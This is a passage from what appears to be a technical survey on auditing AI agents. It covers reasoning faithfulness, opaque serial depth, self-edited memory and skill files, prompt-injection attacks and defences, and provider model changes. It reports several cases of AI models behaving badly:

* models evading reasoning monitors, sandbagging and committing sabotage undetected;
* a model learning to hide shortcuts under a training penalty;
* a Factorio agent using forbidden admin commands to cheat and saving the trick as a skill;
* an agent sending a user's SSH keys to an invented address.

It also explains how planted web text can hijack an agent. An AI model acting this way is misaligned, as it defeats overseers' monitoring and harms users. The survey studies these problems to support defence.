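The vector also affects only whether the model calls a tool, not which tool it calls or what arguments it passes. In Chen Silva's case, calling the return function was reasonable, but the arguments wrongly included the Mastercard. Examining the tool-call vector wouldn't show where that mistake came from.

### Editing and cutting the text

The most direct way to test whether a model's reasoning affects its action is to edit the reasoning text and see what the model does next. Regenerating the whole step changes the reasoning and the action together, so it doesn't show whether one affected the other.

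In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) inserted a contradiction into the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o and let the agent continue. The final answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but in only 20% of maths cases. In one run, the agent was made to start from the premise that humans don't cause climate change, and it still reached almost the same answer as before.

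Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning on factual questions is mostly for show. But the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. It may have used its reasoning to do so, which means an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning had no effect. The numbers are also doubtful, because Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but bases the overall rate of 77% on 30 traces, and the three percentages above would need at least 40. The contrast between facts and arithmetic is still plausible, since a model can recall a well-known fact without working anything out.

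Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected much more data in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, testing nine open-weight models on seven sets of maths, logic, planning and science questions. At each step of the reasoning, they estimated whether the model had already settled on the answer. They used the logit lens, which converts the vector at an earlier layer into probabilities in the way the model normally does at its final layer. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 30%, and checked whether the text had stated the answer by that step.

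The two matched on 61.9% of steps. Of about 168,000 mismatches, 58% came at steps where the estimate had stopped changing but the text still read as if the model were working towards an answer. How well they matched depended far more on the task than on the model. On one set of logic questions, Llama 3.1 8B matched on 91% of steps, while on a planning task Qwen2.5-32B matched on 4%.

The logit lens is only a readout, so Li and colleagues also tested the effect of removing the direction that represents the answer from the model's vectors. This changed whether the final answer was correct in up to 55% of cases, with the largest effect in the strongest of several settings. The result shows that the model uses at least some of the information the logit lens picks up.

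They then replaced the steps written after the model had apparently settled. This left accuracy almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps reduced it more. Cutting the reasoning off at one of those later steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Some of that advantage may come from cutting later, after the useful work is done, but this too suggests that the model didn't need the rest of the reasoning.

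These results suggest that only some of the written reasoning is unnecessary. If random steps matter more than the apparently redundant ones, some of the text affects the answer. Written reasoning also tended to improve accuracy most on the tasks where the timing matched worst, although this pattern depends heavily on the planning task. One explanation is that a few early steps determine the answer and the model then keeps writing.

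The timing measure tracks only the probability of the correct answer, so it can't show when a model settles on a wrong one. An auditor investigating a bad refund would need a version that tracks the probability of the action the agent took.

### Is the reasoning mainly hidden?

Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should assume reasoning happens in the model's internal states, not its text, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Wang compares this view with two others. One is that reasoning happens in the written steps. The other is that a longer output improves the model's performance mainly by giving it more computation, whatever the text contains.

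Some evidence supports each view. In some experiments, models kept much of the benefit of reasoning when meaningless filler replaced the written steps, which suggests that the benefit came from extra computation. But extra computation doesn't explain why particular internal states predict whether an answer will be right, or why steering a few features can improve reasoning without any written steps. Wang takes such findings as the main evidence for hidden reasoning.

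The strongest evidence that a model's written text matters comes from systems that use the text to produce the answer. If a model writes out equations and a separate program solves them, a wrong equation gives a wrong answer, whatever the model computed internally. Agents constantly write text that other programs act on. The return function at Silva's shop used the destination written in the call, so that text affected the outcome even if the reasoning before it did not.

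Wang presents hidden reasoning as a working assumption that only experiments holding the amount of computation fixed could overturn. If editing the model's written reasoning in those experiments repeatedly changed the answer more than editing its internal states did, the written reasoning would be the better place to look for the decision.

On long tasks, hidden and written reasoning are partly one process, because hidden computation produces each word and the words already written feed into the next round. A model can decide in a single round whether to call a tool, so it may decide before writing any text, but a 40-step calculation may take more than one round.

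### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantify this in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations a system can carry out without passing through a step that people can read. Operations that run in parallel count once, because only operations that must wait for earlier ones lengthen the chain.

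The small example is a network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each operation can combine at most two numbers.

1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. That takes 2 operations.
2. Each unit in the second layer multiplies the four results by weights (1 operation), adds the four products in pairs (2), and replaces a negative result with zero (1). That takes 4.
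3. The output multiplies those four results by weights (1) and adds them in pairs (2). That takes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If the network runs ten times, with each output serving as the next input, the whole chain has 90 operations. The opaque serial depth is still 9 if each output is a readable word, because people can check the work after every run, but it rises to 90 if the outputs are numbers that nobody can interpret.

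Most language models are transformers, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones while the model computes a token. The model can send a result from the last layer back to the first only by writing a token, so a chain of reasoning too long for one pass through the layers must go through the text it writes.

Some experimental models don't have this limit because they feed their final vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a word, so their opaque depth grows with each pass. If an agent could save raw vectors to memory and read them back later, neither the model's size nor the length of its text would limit that depth.

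DiffusionGemma, from Google, is a less clear case. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly, passing both the current tokens and a set of vectors from one revision to the next. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, compare it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model from which Google built it. These are upper bounds from the same automatic calculator:

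| Model | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14,856 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the intermediate states | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 |

The calculator overestimates depth. For Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a lower figure by hand, 11,662. The largest figure for DiffusionGemma assumes 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the depth about a third as large.

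DiffusionGemma's depth is either 1.1 or 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, depending on whether the vectors count as readable. To test whether they do, Engels and colleagues reduced each vector to a few likely tokens. Keeping the eight most likely tokens at each position, or only those with a probability above 3%, didn't reduce performance on maths, science and programming tests. With the 3% cut-off, most of the remaining tokens matched or resembled the final word at that position or a nearby one. When eight were kept, seven were often arbitrary, because late in the process the model was already confident of its first choice.

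These results support the lower figure. Engels and colleagues caution, however, that someone who can read each intermediate state may still not be able to follow how the model got from one to the next, since every word in the block can change at once.

### A stricter rule for readable steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to decide which steps are readable, and DiffusionGemma shows how much can depend on that. In September 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, proposed a stricter rule. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a step as readable only if it meets three conditions:

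- The model learned to produce its outputs there by imitating text or other material that people can understand.
- Developers haven't since added outputs without such a meaning, such as raw vectors or invented symbols.
- Developers haven't modified the model to treat those outputs as some other kind of data.

A developer can check these conditions before training begins. For a standard transformer, the depth is then roughly

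L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the vectors, S is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the number of layers doubles this, but doubling the length of the text adds only 60. The results aren't directly comparable with Google's, because the two methods allow different basic operations.

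By this measure, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Sheffield and colleagues class DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because the vectors it passes along didn't come from learning to imitate text. They know of evidence that those vectors are mostly readable, but they expect methods for reading them to become less effective as models grow.

Someone auditing DiffusionGemma today should give more weight to the experiments on the model itself than to the Redwood rule. A company choosing a design it hasn't yet trained has nothing to experiment on, but it can still apply the rule. However, the rule counts text as readable even if training has turned it into gibberish. A low depth therefore limits how long a model can reason without writing anything down, but doesn't guarantee that people will understand what it writes.

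A low depth also leaves room for short hidden decisions, which fits what developers report about their newest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and could sometimes commit sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety documents, that Google's model can also often evade monitors that read its reasoning, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

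Nobody outside OpenAI knows why Astra's reasoning became less revealing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has put Astra's depth at less than twice that of GPT-4. But Sheffield and colleagues point out that it could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, so a change in design may have contributed. Training may have too.

### Penalizing what the model writes

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its actions, even when the model's design stays the same. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

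The penalty taught the model, in part, to stop mentioning shortcuts, so anyone who judged the training by reading the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. An auditor relying on written reasoning should therefore ask whether the developer has ever rewarded or penalized that text, even by accident, and compare the text with the actions in the log.

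The same problem could affect attempts to make reasoning more honest. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest, but haven't yet tried, penalizing a model during training when a probe can confidently predict its action before the reasoning starts, so that the reasoning has more influence on the action. The model might learn to decide later, or it might still decide just as early but represent the decision in a form the probe can't detect.

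## How memory and instruction files shape later actions

An agent can start behaving differently without any training. If it saves notes, procedures and instructions in one session and the harness loads them in the next, the same weights receive a different input and may produce a different action. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability have come from such additions around the model, without changes to the model.

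People can read these files, unlike the weights, but the files may change often, sometimes at the agent's own request.

### From a complaint to a refund three weeks later

Prime Agent, an open-source harness released in August 2026, lets a model edit part of its own instructions. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of editable entry. Prompt notes hold instructions about behaviour, memories hold facts, skills hold procedures the agent can run, and subagent specifications describe roles for helper agents. The base prompt and the weights stay fixed.

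Prime Agent's developers built it for programming and other long tasks, but an agent running a refund desk could use the same mechanism. Suppose a customer complains that the agent demanded three photos of a broken $15 mug.

1. The harness adds the complaint to the session's history, which it never overwrites.
2. The agent requests an edit to its instructions. (Alternatively, a command can start a separate model call that reads the history and makes the edit.) The new prompt note says "Don't ask for photos of cheap items."
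3. The harness applies the edit between two turns and records what triggered it and what it was meant to achieve.
4. A local entry would apply only to this session. The agent has asked for a global one, so later sessions receive it too.
5. Three weeks later, another customer reports a broken $60 lamp. The harness puts the note into the model's input, the model decides that $60 is cheap, and the agent pays without asking for a photo.

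The log of the last session shows an ordinary refund. Someone would have to rerun the case without the note to confirm that the note caused the refund. The edit record would at least show that the note came from a complaint about a mug.

Prime Agent also keeps earlier versions of each entry, so an operator can restore the instructions from before the complaint. But rolling back the note doesn't recover the money or change other entries the agent wrote while following it, such as a memory that customers are happier when nobody asks for photos.

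Karten and colleagues saw a harmful entry of this kind in a run of Factorio, a factory-building game. The agent found administrator commands that could place resources directly in its machines. It used them despite a recurring prompt against cheating, then saved the trick as a reusable skill. The researchers conclude that such agents need minimal permissions, independent checks on the state of the world, and rollback that people can audit. The permissions matter most here, because they can stop the agent from running the commands whatever its skill files contain.

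### Files that matter and files that don't

A saved skill does nothing until the agent loads it. Only 3.2% of the runs examined in *SkillCore* (2026) included a successful skill load followed by further actions. A company could carefully review a large folder of skills that has almost no effect on its agent.

Removing a loaded file can show how much it matters. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports such a test on an agent with a 9-billion-parameter model, whose harness had built up a file of lessons from earlier work. Deleting the file lowered the score by 0.049 on development tasks and 0.076 on held-out tasks. Removing the harness's exit gate or its four hard blocks did not measurably change the development score.

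The lessons file helped only when the harness also included a ledger, so someone who tested it without the ledger might have concluded that it was useless. With the ledger alone, the agent scored about the same as the bare model, but with both it scored 0.076 and 0.092 higher on the two sets of tasks.

### Tallam's five layers

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides a persistent agent into five layers that can change, and gives each layer scores between 0 and 1:

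| Layer | Rate of change | Influence on other layers | Reversibility | Readability | Governance load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training in how to behave and what to refuse | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description, such as role prompts and character files | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
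| Memory, meaning what the agent has stored and can retrieve | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Changes to the weights while the agent is in use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The last column estimates how hard a layer is to govern:

load = rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) / (readability + 0.05)

For memory, this is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60 = 0.61. The self-description changes fastest but has the lowest load, because people can easily read it and change it back.

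Tallam chose the scores to illustrate the formula and didn't measure them. The ranking depends on these scores: halving the rate of change for the weights would cut their load to 0.45 and put memory first. In a harness like Prime Agent, where the weights don't change during use, their load would be zero.

In Tallam's account, the layers affect each other. A self-description influences what the agent notices and stores. If someone later corrects the self-description, the memories formed under the old version remain. This "ratchet problem" gets worse the longer the correction takes.

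### Restoring the file but keeping the memory

Tallam tested this with an agent built on gpt-4.1-mini. The agent's original self-description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty, and an edited version called for quick, decisive answers with few caveats. In a training phase under the edited version, users repeatedly said they preferred speed and confidence, and the agent decided which of these exchanges to store.

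The agent then faced five ambiguous tasks. They concerned a security patch with incomplete data, a suspicious payment, advice on communicating a data breach, a vendor contract, and an urgent software fix. A larger model, gpt-4.1, scored the answers:

| Condition | Self-description | Stored memory | Decisive trait | Thoroughness | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | No | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
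| Edit only | Edited | No | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Yes | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original | Yes | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit raised the trait score from 2.0 to 7.0, and restoring the original file brought it down only to 5.4. The share of the shift that survived was

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

By the same calculation, 94% of the loss in thoroughness remained. Anyone who checked only the file would have found the original text and expected a careful agent.

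This experiment is small, with one model family, five tasks and a judge from the same family as the agent. It also doesn't show that the edited file caused the lasting change. The memory contained users' requests for fast, confident answers, and an agent that kept its original self-description might have stored the same requests and become just as decisive. The experiment would need such an agent as a control to separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the users.

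Tallam's follow-up pilot tested gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten tasks. It measured numerically, without using a model as judge, how far each answer's meaning was from that of the control answer. After the self-description was restored, answers were still on average 78% to 80% as far from the control as they had been with both the edited self-description and the memory.

This result is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the memory this time was a fixed set of 50 technical questions and answers, unrelated to the tasks or the edit. Tallam acknowledges that adding almost any text to the input might change the answers by a similar amount. Tallam also compared each control answer only with itself, so the pilot doesn't show how much two answers would differ by chance.

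Neither experiment included a condition that both restored the file and cleared the memory. Tallam plans to add one, but notes that the model would then receive exactly the same input as in the control. So if the weights are fixed, an operator can restore the agent's original tendencies by restoring every file the harness loads. This can't undo what the agent has already done, and it erases anything useful in the memory.

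### Does the action follow the right information?

Clearing a memory shows whether it has any effect, but not whether the agent uses it properly. Suppose a customer's record says that the shop has already refunded an order. If the agent uses this record properly, changing "already refunded" to "not refunded" should change what it does, but changing the customer's favourite colour should not.

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, turns this into a score. The agent must choose one of six actions, such as option A, a veto or a deferral. Jia fixes the correct action before each trial and keeps it out of the prompt. The score is

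B = P(correct new action | relevant change) − P(action departs from the original | irrelevant change)

An agent that switches correctly in 90 of 100 cases when the refund record changes, and needlessly in 5 of 100 when the favourite colour changes, scores 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. An agent that always does the same thing scores 0, because it never switches in either case.

Jia also removed altogether the information that determined the correct action. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B chose correctly 99.8% of the time with that information and 3.7% without it. Random guessing among six actions would be right about 17% of the time, so the model probably fell back on a default action that was usually wrong.

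A less thorough deletion reduced accuracy far less, by an average of 4.1 percentage points across four models, probably because some of the deciding information was still in the input.

The test shows that the deciding field controlled the action, but the main objection is that the agent had little to work out. Jia acknowledges that the field contained a code for the action, and in a separate experiment, two models chose correctly every time when they received only that field. Following such a code is much easier than interpreting a memory like "be generous with long-standing customers".

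In the same experiment, Jia substituted the deciding field from a different case, a mistake that could easily happen with real records. gpt-5.4-mini followed the wrong field 95.8% of the time and qwen3-max 53.3%. Adding a simple check that the field belonged to the current case, and deferring if it didn't, reduced both figures to 3.3%. A refund desk could use such a check to catch a note filed under the wrong customer.

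Jia's test on real software issues is less open to the objection, because the prompts didn't contain the answer. Six models had to find the file that needed changing in each of 300 issues. A predictor of whether the correct file would be among a model's top three choices reached an AUROC of 0.873 using information such as the model's identity and stated confidence. Adding a binding score raised this to 0.935. The score therefore provides some information about reliability on real work, at least for finding the right file.

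### Training readable rules into the weights

Developers are also moving rules in the other direction, from files and harness code into the model's weights. They do this partly because agents rarely load their skills, and partly because long instructions in the input add to the cost of every step. In *SIRI* (2026), the agent uses a bank of skills during training and then runs without it.

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with whole harnesses in *Harness-Zero*. They first developed specialized harnesses for spreadsheets, everyday apps and chemistry. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, then attempted training tasks in a bare harness while GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed each response before it took effect. The reviewer had private guidance based on the specialized harness and rewrote responses that didn't follow it. Finally, Ye and colleagues trained the small model on the corrected runs and removed the reviewer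 and the guidance.

Before training, the model succeeded on 23.3% of tasks in the bare harness and 41.7% with the specialized harnesses attached. After training, it succeeded on 44.3% in the bare harness. The trained model also processed 27% to 87% less input text per task.

Ye and colleagues then looked at 28 behaviours that the untrained model had shown only with a specialized harness. On the tasks where the harness had produced them, the trained model showed these behaviours 82.3% of the time on average. Some had come from readable code that intervened in the agent's loop, and the trained model now usually did these on its own. It validated its final chemistry answer in 45 of 47 cases and avoided repeating failed calls in 22 of 31.

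The transfer was incomplete in chemistry, where the trained model solved 30% of tasks, compared with 38% for the untrained model with its harness. That harness also supplied specialist knowledge and working validation tools. Some functions, such as managing a long conversation history, still need a harness.

Training on successful runs doesn't necessarily transfer control to the model. Yang, Chai and Wen (2026), in *Harness Annealing*, test this by taking the harness away and measuring

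gap = score with more harness support − score with less

Their full harness tracks progress, organizes the work into phases and checks draft answers. These are the scores of several versions of Qwen3.5-9B on questions about software repositories:

| Training | Tools only | Full harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 59.93 | 66.79 | 6.86 |
| Copying complete runs made with the full harness | 16.51 | 62.19 | 45.68 |
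| Learning to write out the harness's decisions as well as the actions | 71.99 | 75.70 | 3.71 |
| The same, followed by examples with less and less support | 77.00 | 76.45 | −0.55 |

The model that copied complete runs became much more dependent on the harness. It had apparently learned to carry out the steps the harness supplied, but not to choose them itself. The model in the last row did slightly better without the extra support, so by this measure it could do the harness's work itself.

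A separate test of whether the model correctly stops or keeps investigating supports this. Without the harness's cues, the model's score rose from 64.43 to 87.79 out of 100 over the gradual training. The results come from one training run per model size, and not every model starts with the gap. A larger 35-billion-parameter model already did better with tools alone on these questions before any training.

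### When removing a rule changes nothing

A gap of zero between scores with and without a rule can mean that the model has already absorbed the rule, or that it fails even with the rule. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, tested public skills on Qwen3.6-27B and found both cases. The model scored perfectly with and without the skill on 82 skills, and scored zero both ways on 18. Deleting every skill with no measurable benefit would treat these two groups alike.

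They therefore look at how well the model does without the skill. A high score could still mean only that the task was easy, so they accept it only if at least one other model does better with the skill than without it. Nearly half of the high scores failed this check.

Even this method is only moderately reliable. Repeating the judgment with a second task for the same skill gave an agreement of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.23 for judgments based on the benefit alone. Judgments also differed between models, so a team that changes its model would have to test again.

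The same ambiguity arises with a refund policy. If deleting "refund only to the original payment method" doesn't change what the agent does, the model may have learned the rule in training, or the text may never have affected its actions. Checking where the refunds go would distinguish the two. Replacing the rule with a different one would also help, because a model that learned the old rule in training might keep following it.

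### Putting the text back

*When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that restoring a trained-in instruction often makes a model perform worse. The researchers trained models to behave as if they had a particular prompt or set of hints, then gave the text back. In 8 of 14 combinations of model and task, performance fell and many answers that had been correct without the text became wrong. On medical questions, for example, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B dropped from 74.8% to 65.3%.

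The largest effect was in a small navigation game, where restoring the hints turned 41.2% of wins into losses. Some of those games would have changed by chance, because the model played each one once per condition, with random sampling. The overall win rate fell less, from 63.8% to 52.6%. All these results come from one training run per combination.

Other studies found similar conflicts with harnesses. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) describes a model that had learned to compare possible criminal charges by itself. Its reasoning got worse when the old harness supplied similar cases again. In *JoMoHa* (2026), the same saved harness lowered the success rate by 4.0 percentage points with an earlier version of the weights and by 17.0 points with a later one. Keeping a copy of the old rules therefore doesn't guarantee that an operator can restore the old behaviour.

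Wang, Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the model to give the same output with and without the text. The text then overturned a smaller share of correct answers in 12 of the 14 combinations. But an instruction can't control a model whose output is the same without it. If a shop lowers its refund limit from $500 to $200, the new text must override what the model learned about the old limit. These experiments restored the original text and did not test a changed rule.

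Rules absorbed in training can also make logs misleading. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) points out that if developers remove a skill's text but train on responses written with its help, they may reward the model for referring to guidance that is no longer in its context. An auditor could then find an agent citing a rule that isn't in any of its files. *EDGE-OPD* (2026) warns that someone could deliberately use this kind of training to give a model a persona or other behaviour that its prompts don't reveal.

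A rule in an agent's own notes can also end up in the weights of a later model. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stress that saving a skill leaves the weights unchanged, but they also train a new model on records of their robot agent's work, using only records that pass an independent check. Karten and colleagues likewise suggest using Prime Agent's records to train later models. If a developer did this without filtering out the Factorio exploit, the next model might learn to cheat, and deleting the skill file would no longer be enough to stop it.

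## Control by tool outputs and outside providers

Outsiders can change what an agent does without changing its files, so a company can review every file its agent loads and still not control the agent's actions. Anyone who writes a web page, email or document that the agent reads can put text into the model's input, and the model's provider can replace the model with a different one.

### How a web page can give orders

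Suppose a refund agent opens a courier's web page to check on a parcel, and a stranger has added an instruction to the page for AI agents to refund the order. If the agent obeys, the stranger has made the refund decision. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

It works because a language model reads everything as one stream of tokens, including the shop's policy, the customer's message and the courier's page. The harness can mark the page as untrusted, but the mark is just more text, and even a model that has learned to respect such marks may sometimes fail to. Ordinary code doesn't have this problem. The gate in Chen Silva's case compared the refund's destination with a list, so it could not treat the destination as an instruction.

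*RAISED* (2026) points out that some instructions in tool results are legitimate, such as a request to enter a code sent to the user's inbox, so ignoring all of them isn't a solution either.

In labelling runs, Chen and colleagues can treat a planted tool result as the root cause of an unsafe action. They record the later steps that carried out the action in a separate chain.

An attacker doesn't always gain anything when an agent obeys injected instructions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Suppose an assistant has permission to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If an attacker emails it an order to send the calendar, the attacker learns only what a meeting request would have revealed, so Dongol doesn't count this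 as a leak. 
It would be a leak if the attacker got the assistant to include a password-reset code, because the reference agent would never have sent it.

This definition works for questions about secrets but is too narrow for questions about control, because a stranger who triggers a refund has controlled an action even if no secret leaks.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, for a total of 720 attempts per model in each mode. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results:

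| Model | Harness and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Claude Code, auto mode | 0% for each |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of a person.

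The harness mattered a lot for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate fell by more than two-thirds with Auto-review. The gap between 0.09% and 19.03%, measured with few safeguards on either side, probably comes mostly from the models. But the evaluation didn't run Claude in Codex or GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code, so it can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Both harnesses used the same browser tools, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

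Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, although it didn't see the scenarios in advance. The test also used attacks optimized against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the models tested, and this could have biased the comparison either way. Attacks that work on one Claude model may transfer better to other Claude models than to OpenAI's, but Anthropic may also have fixed the weaknesses of Opus 4.7 in its later models. The evaluation didn't test attacks tuned to each target model, which a determined attacker would use.

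Zero successes in 720 attempts also doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the attempts were independent, a true rate of up to about 0.4% would be compatible with the result. But the ten attempts at each scenario are much alike, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%.

Results on another benchmark suggest that repeated attempts are far from independent. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 38%. For Opus 5, the 15-attempt figure was 2.0%. The post concludes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

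### Fixing the plan before reading

Some designs assume that a model may obey planted text and limit what the text can change. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025:

1. A planner model, which reads only the user's request, writes a complete program of tool calls.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.
3. When the program needs information from an email or web page, a second model reads the text and returns a value, such as a date. This model can't change the program.
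4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and can refuse to pass it to a sensitive tool.

Planted text can then corrupt a value the program uses but can't add a step. If the program refunds lost parcels, a false notice on the courier's page could still trigger a refund. It couldn't make the agent send the customer's address to a stranger, because the program contains no such step.

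The drawback is that the planner has to foresee everything. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to change its plan after reading something. CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of four models.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that look at a screen and click. The planner never sees the screen, so it writes a branch for each situation it can anticipate. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for the simpler tasks in earlier work. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. Repeated attempts help only if there is a way to identify the successful one.

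An outsider can still influence which branch the agent takes. In one attack, an advertisement imitates a cookie pop-up. The program includes a step for dealing with such pop-ups, so the agent clicks the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site without departing from its plan. Foerster and colleagues tried two additional checks, but neither reliably stopped such attacks.

A simpler option is to permanently switch off, before the agent reads anything untrusted, every tool that planted text could lead it to misuse. Dongol proves that the agent then leaks nothing that the reference agent wouldn't also leak. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call, and that secrets and the safeguards' responses don't affect when the model obeys. It also covers only agents with a fixed plan, not agents like Silva's, whose model chooses every call.

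An agent that reads an email before disabling its "send" tool can leak data in between, but one that disables the tool first can't reply to the email. The proof doesn't account for this loss, because the reference agent can't reply either. A harness that blocked every call would also count as secure.

### Checking where values come from

ROPE restricts where sensitive values may come from, without fixing the agent's plan in advance. A router model reads the user's request, but no emails or web pages, and sets a rule for each sensitive value, such as the recipient of a payment. Ordinary code records where each piece of text came from and blocks a tool call if a sensitive value in it doesn't appear in a permitted source. If the user asks the agent to reply to Lily, for example, the agent can take her address from an email whose authenticated sender is Lily, but not from a web page that lists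 an address for her.

These are some of the AgentDyn results with GPT-4o-mini, an older model:

| Defence | Tasks completed when not under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Repeating the user's instructions in the prompt | 50.0% | 32.9% |
| DRIFT, which plans from the request and allows some updates | 18.3% | 3.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% |

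Hiding untrusted text from the planner can also cause errors. In one task, a defence called PFI masked the email addresses in the user's inbox. The agent invented an address for the recipient and sent the user's SSH keys to it.

ROPE has gaps too. Across all the standard tests, 51 attacks succeeded. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for a hotel the attacker was promoting. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive choice to text the attacker could edit. ROPE also refused to pay a genuine electricity bill because the account number appeared only in the bill, which is also where a forged number would appear.

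The router now has a good deal of control, because it determines which sources count. When Ma and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash as the router, Gemini loosened more of the rules, and the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 5.8%. Forbidding any loosening reduced the attack success rate to zero with every router they tried, but the system then completed only 15% to 18% of tasks with the cheaper routers. An auditor of such a system should therefore test the router as well as the agent's main model.

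*CapLite* (2026) handles cases like the electricity bill by asking the user to confirm any sensitive value that appears only in a tool result. It commits to all its changes before reading any results. A separate check of the logs found no violation of its rules in 25,452 runs, but the protection for confirmed values still depends on how carefully the user checks them.

### When the provider changes the model

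OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the Trajectory Labs results on August 7, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new version could change those results. Any test result can go out of date when a provider updates part of the system, and the provider may not announce the update.

Many companies use a model through an API, a connection that accepts text and returns text. The provider could update the model without changing its name, route some requests to a cheaper model, or serve a quantized copy, with weights rounded to save memory and computing time. Customers might notice only that the agent was behaving differently, as with Anthropic's harness changes in spring 2026.

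*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways, which resell access to other companies' models. It used classifiers trained to recognize each model from features of its answers. On OpenAI's own API, the classifier correctly identified 97% of GPT-5's responses. On the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%.

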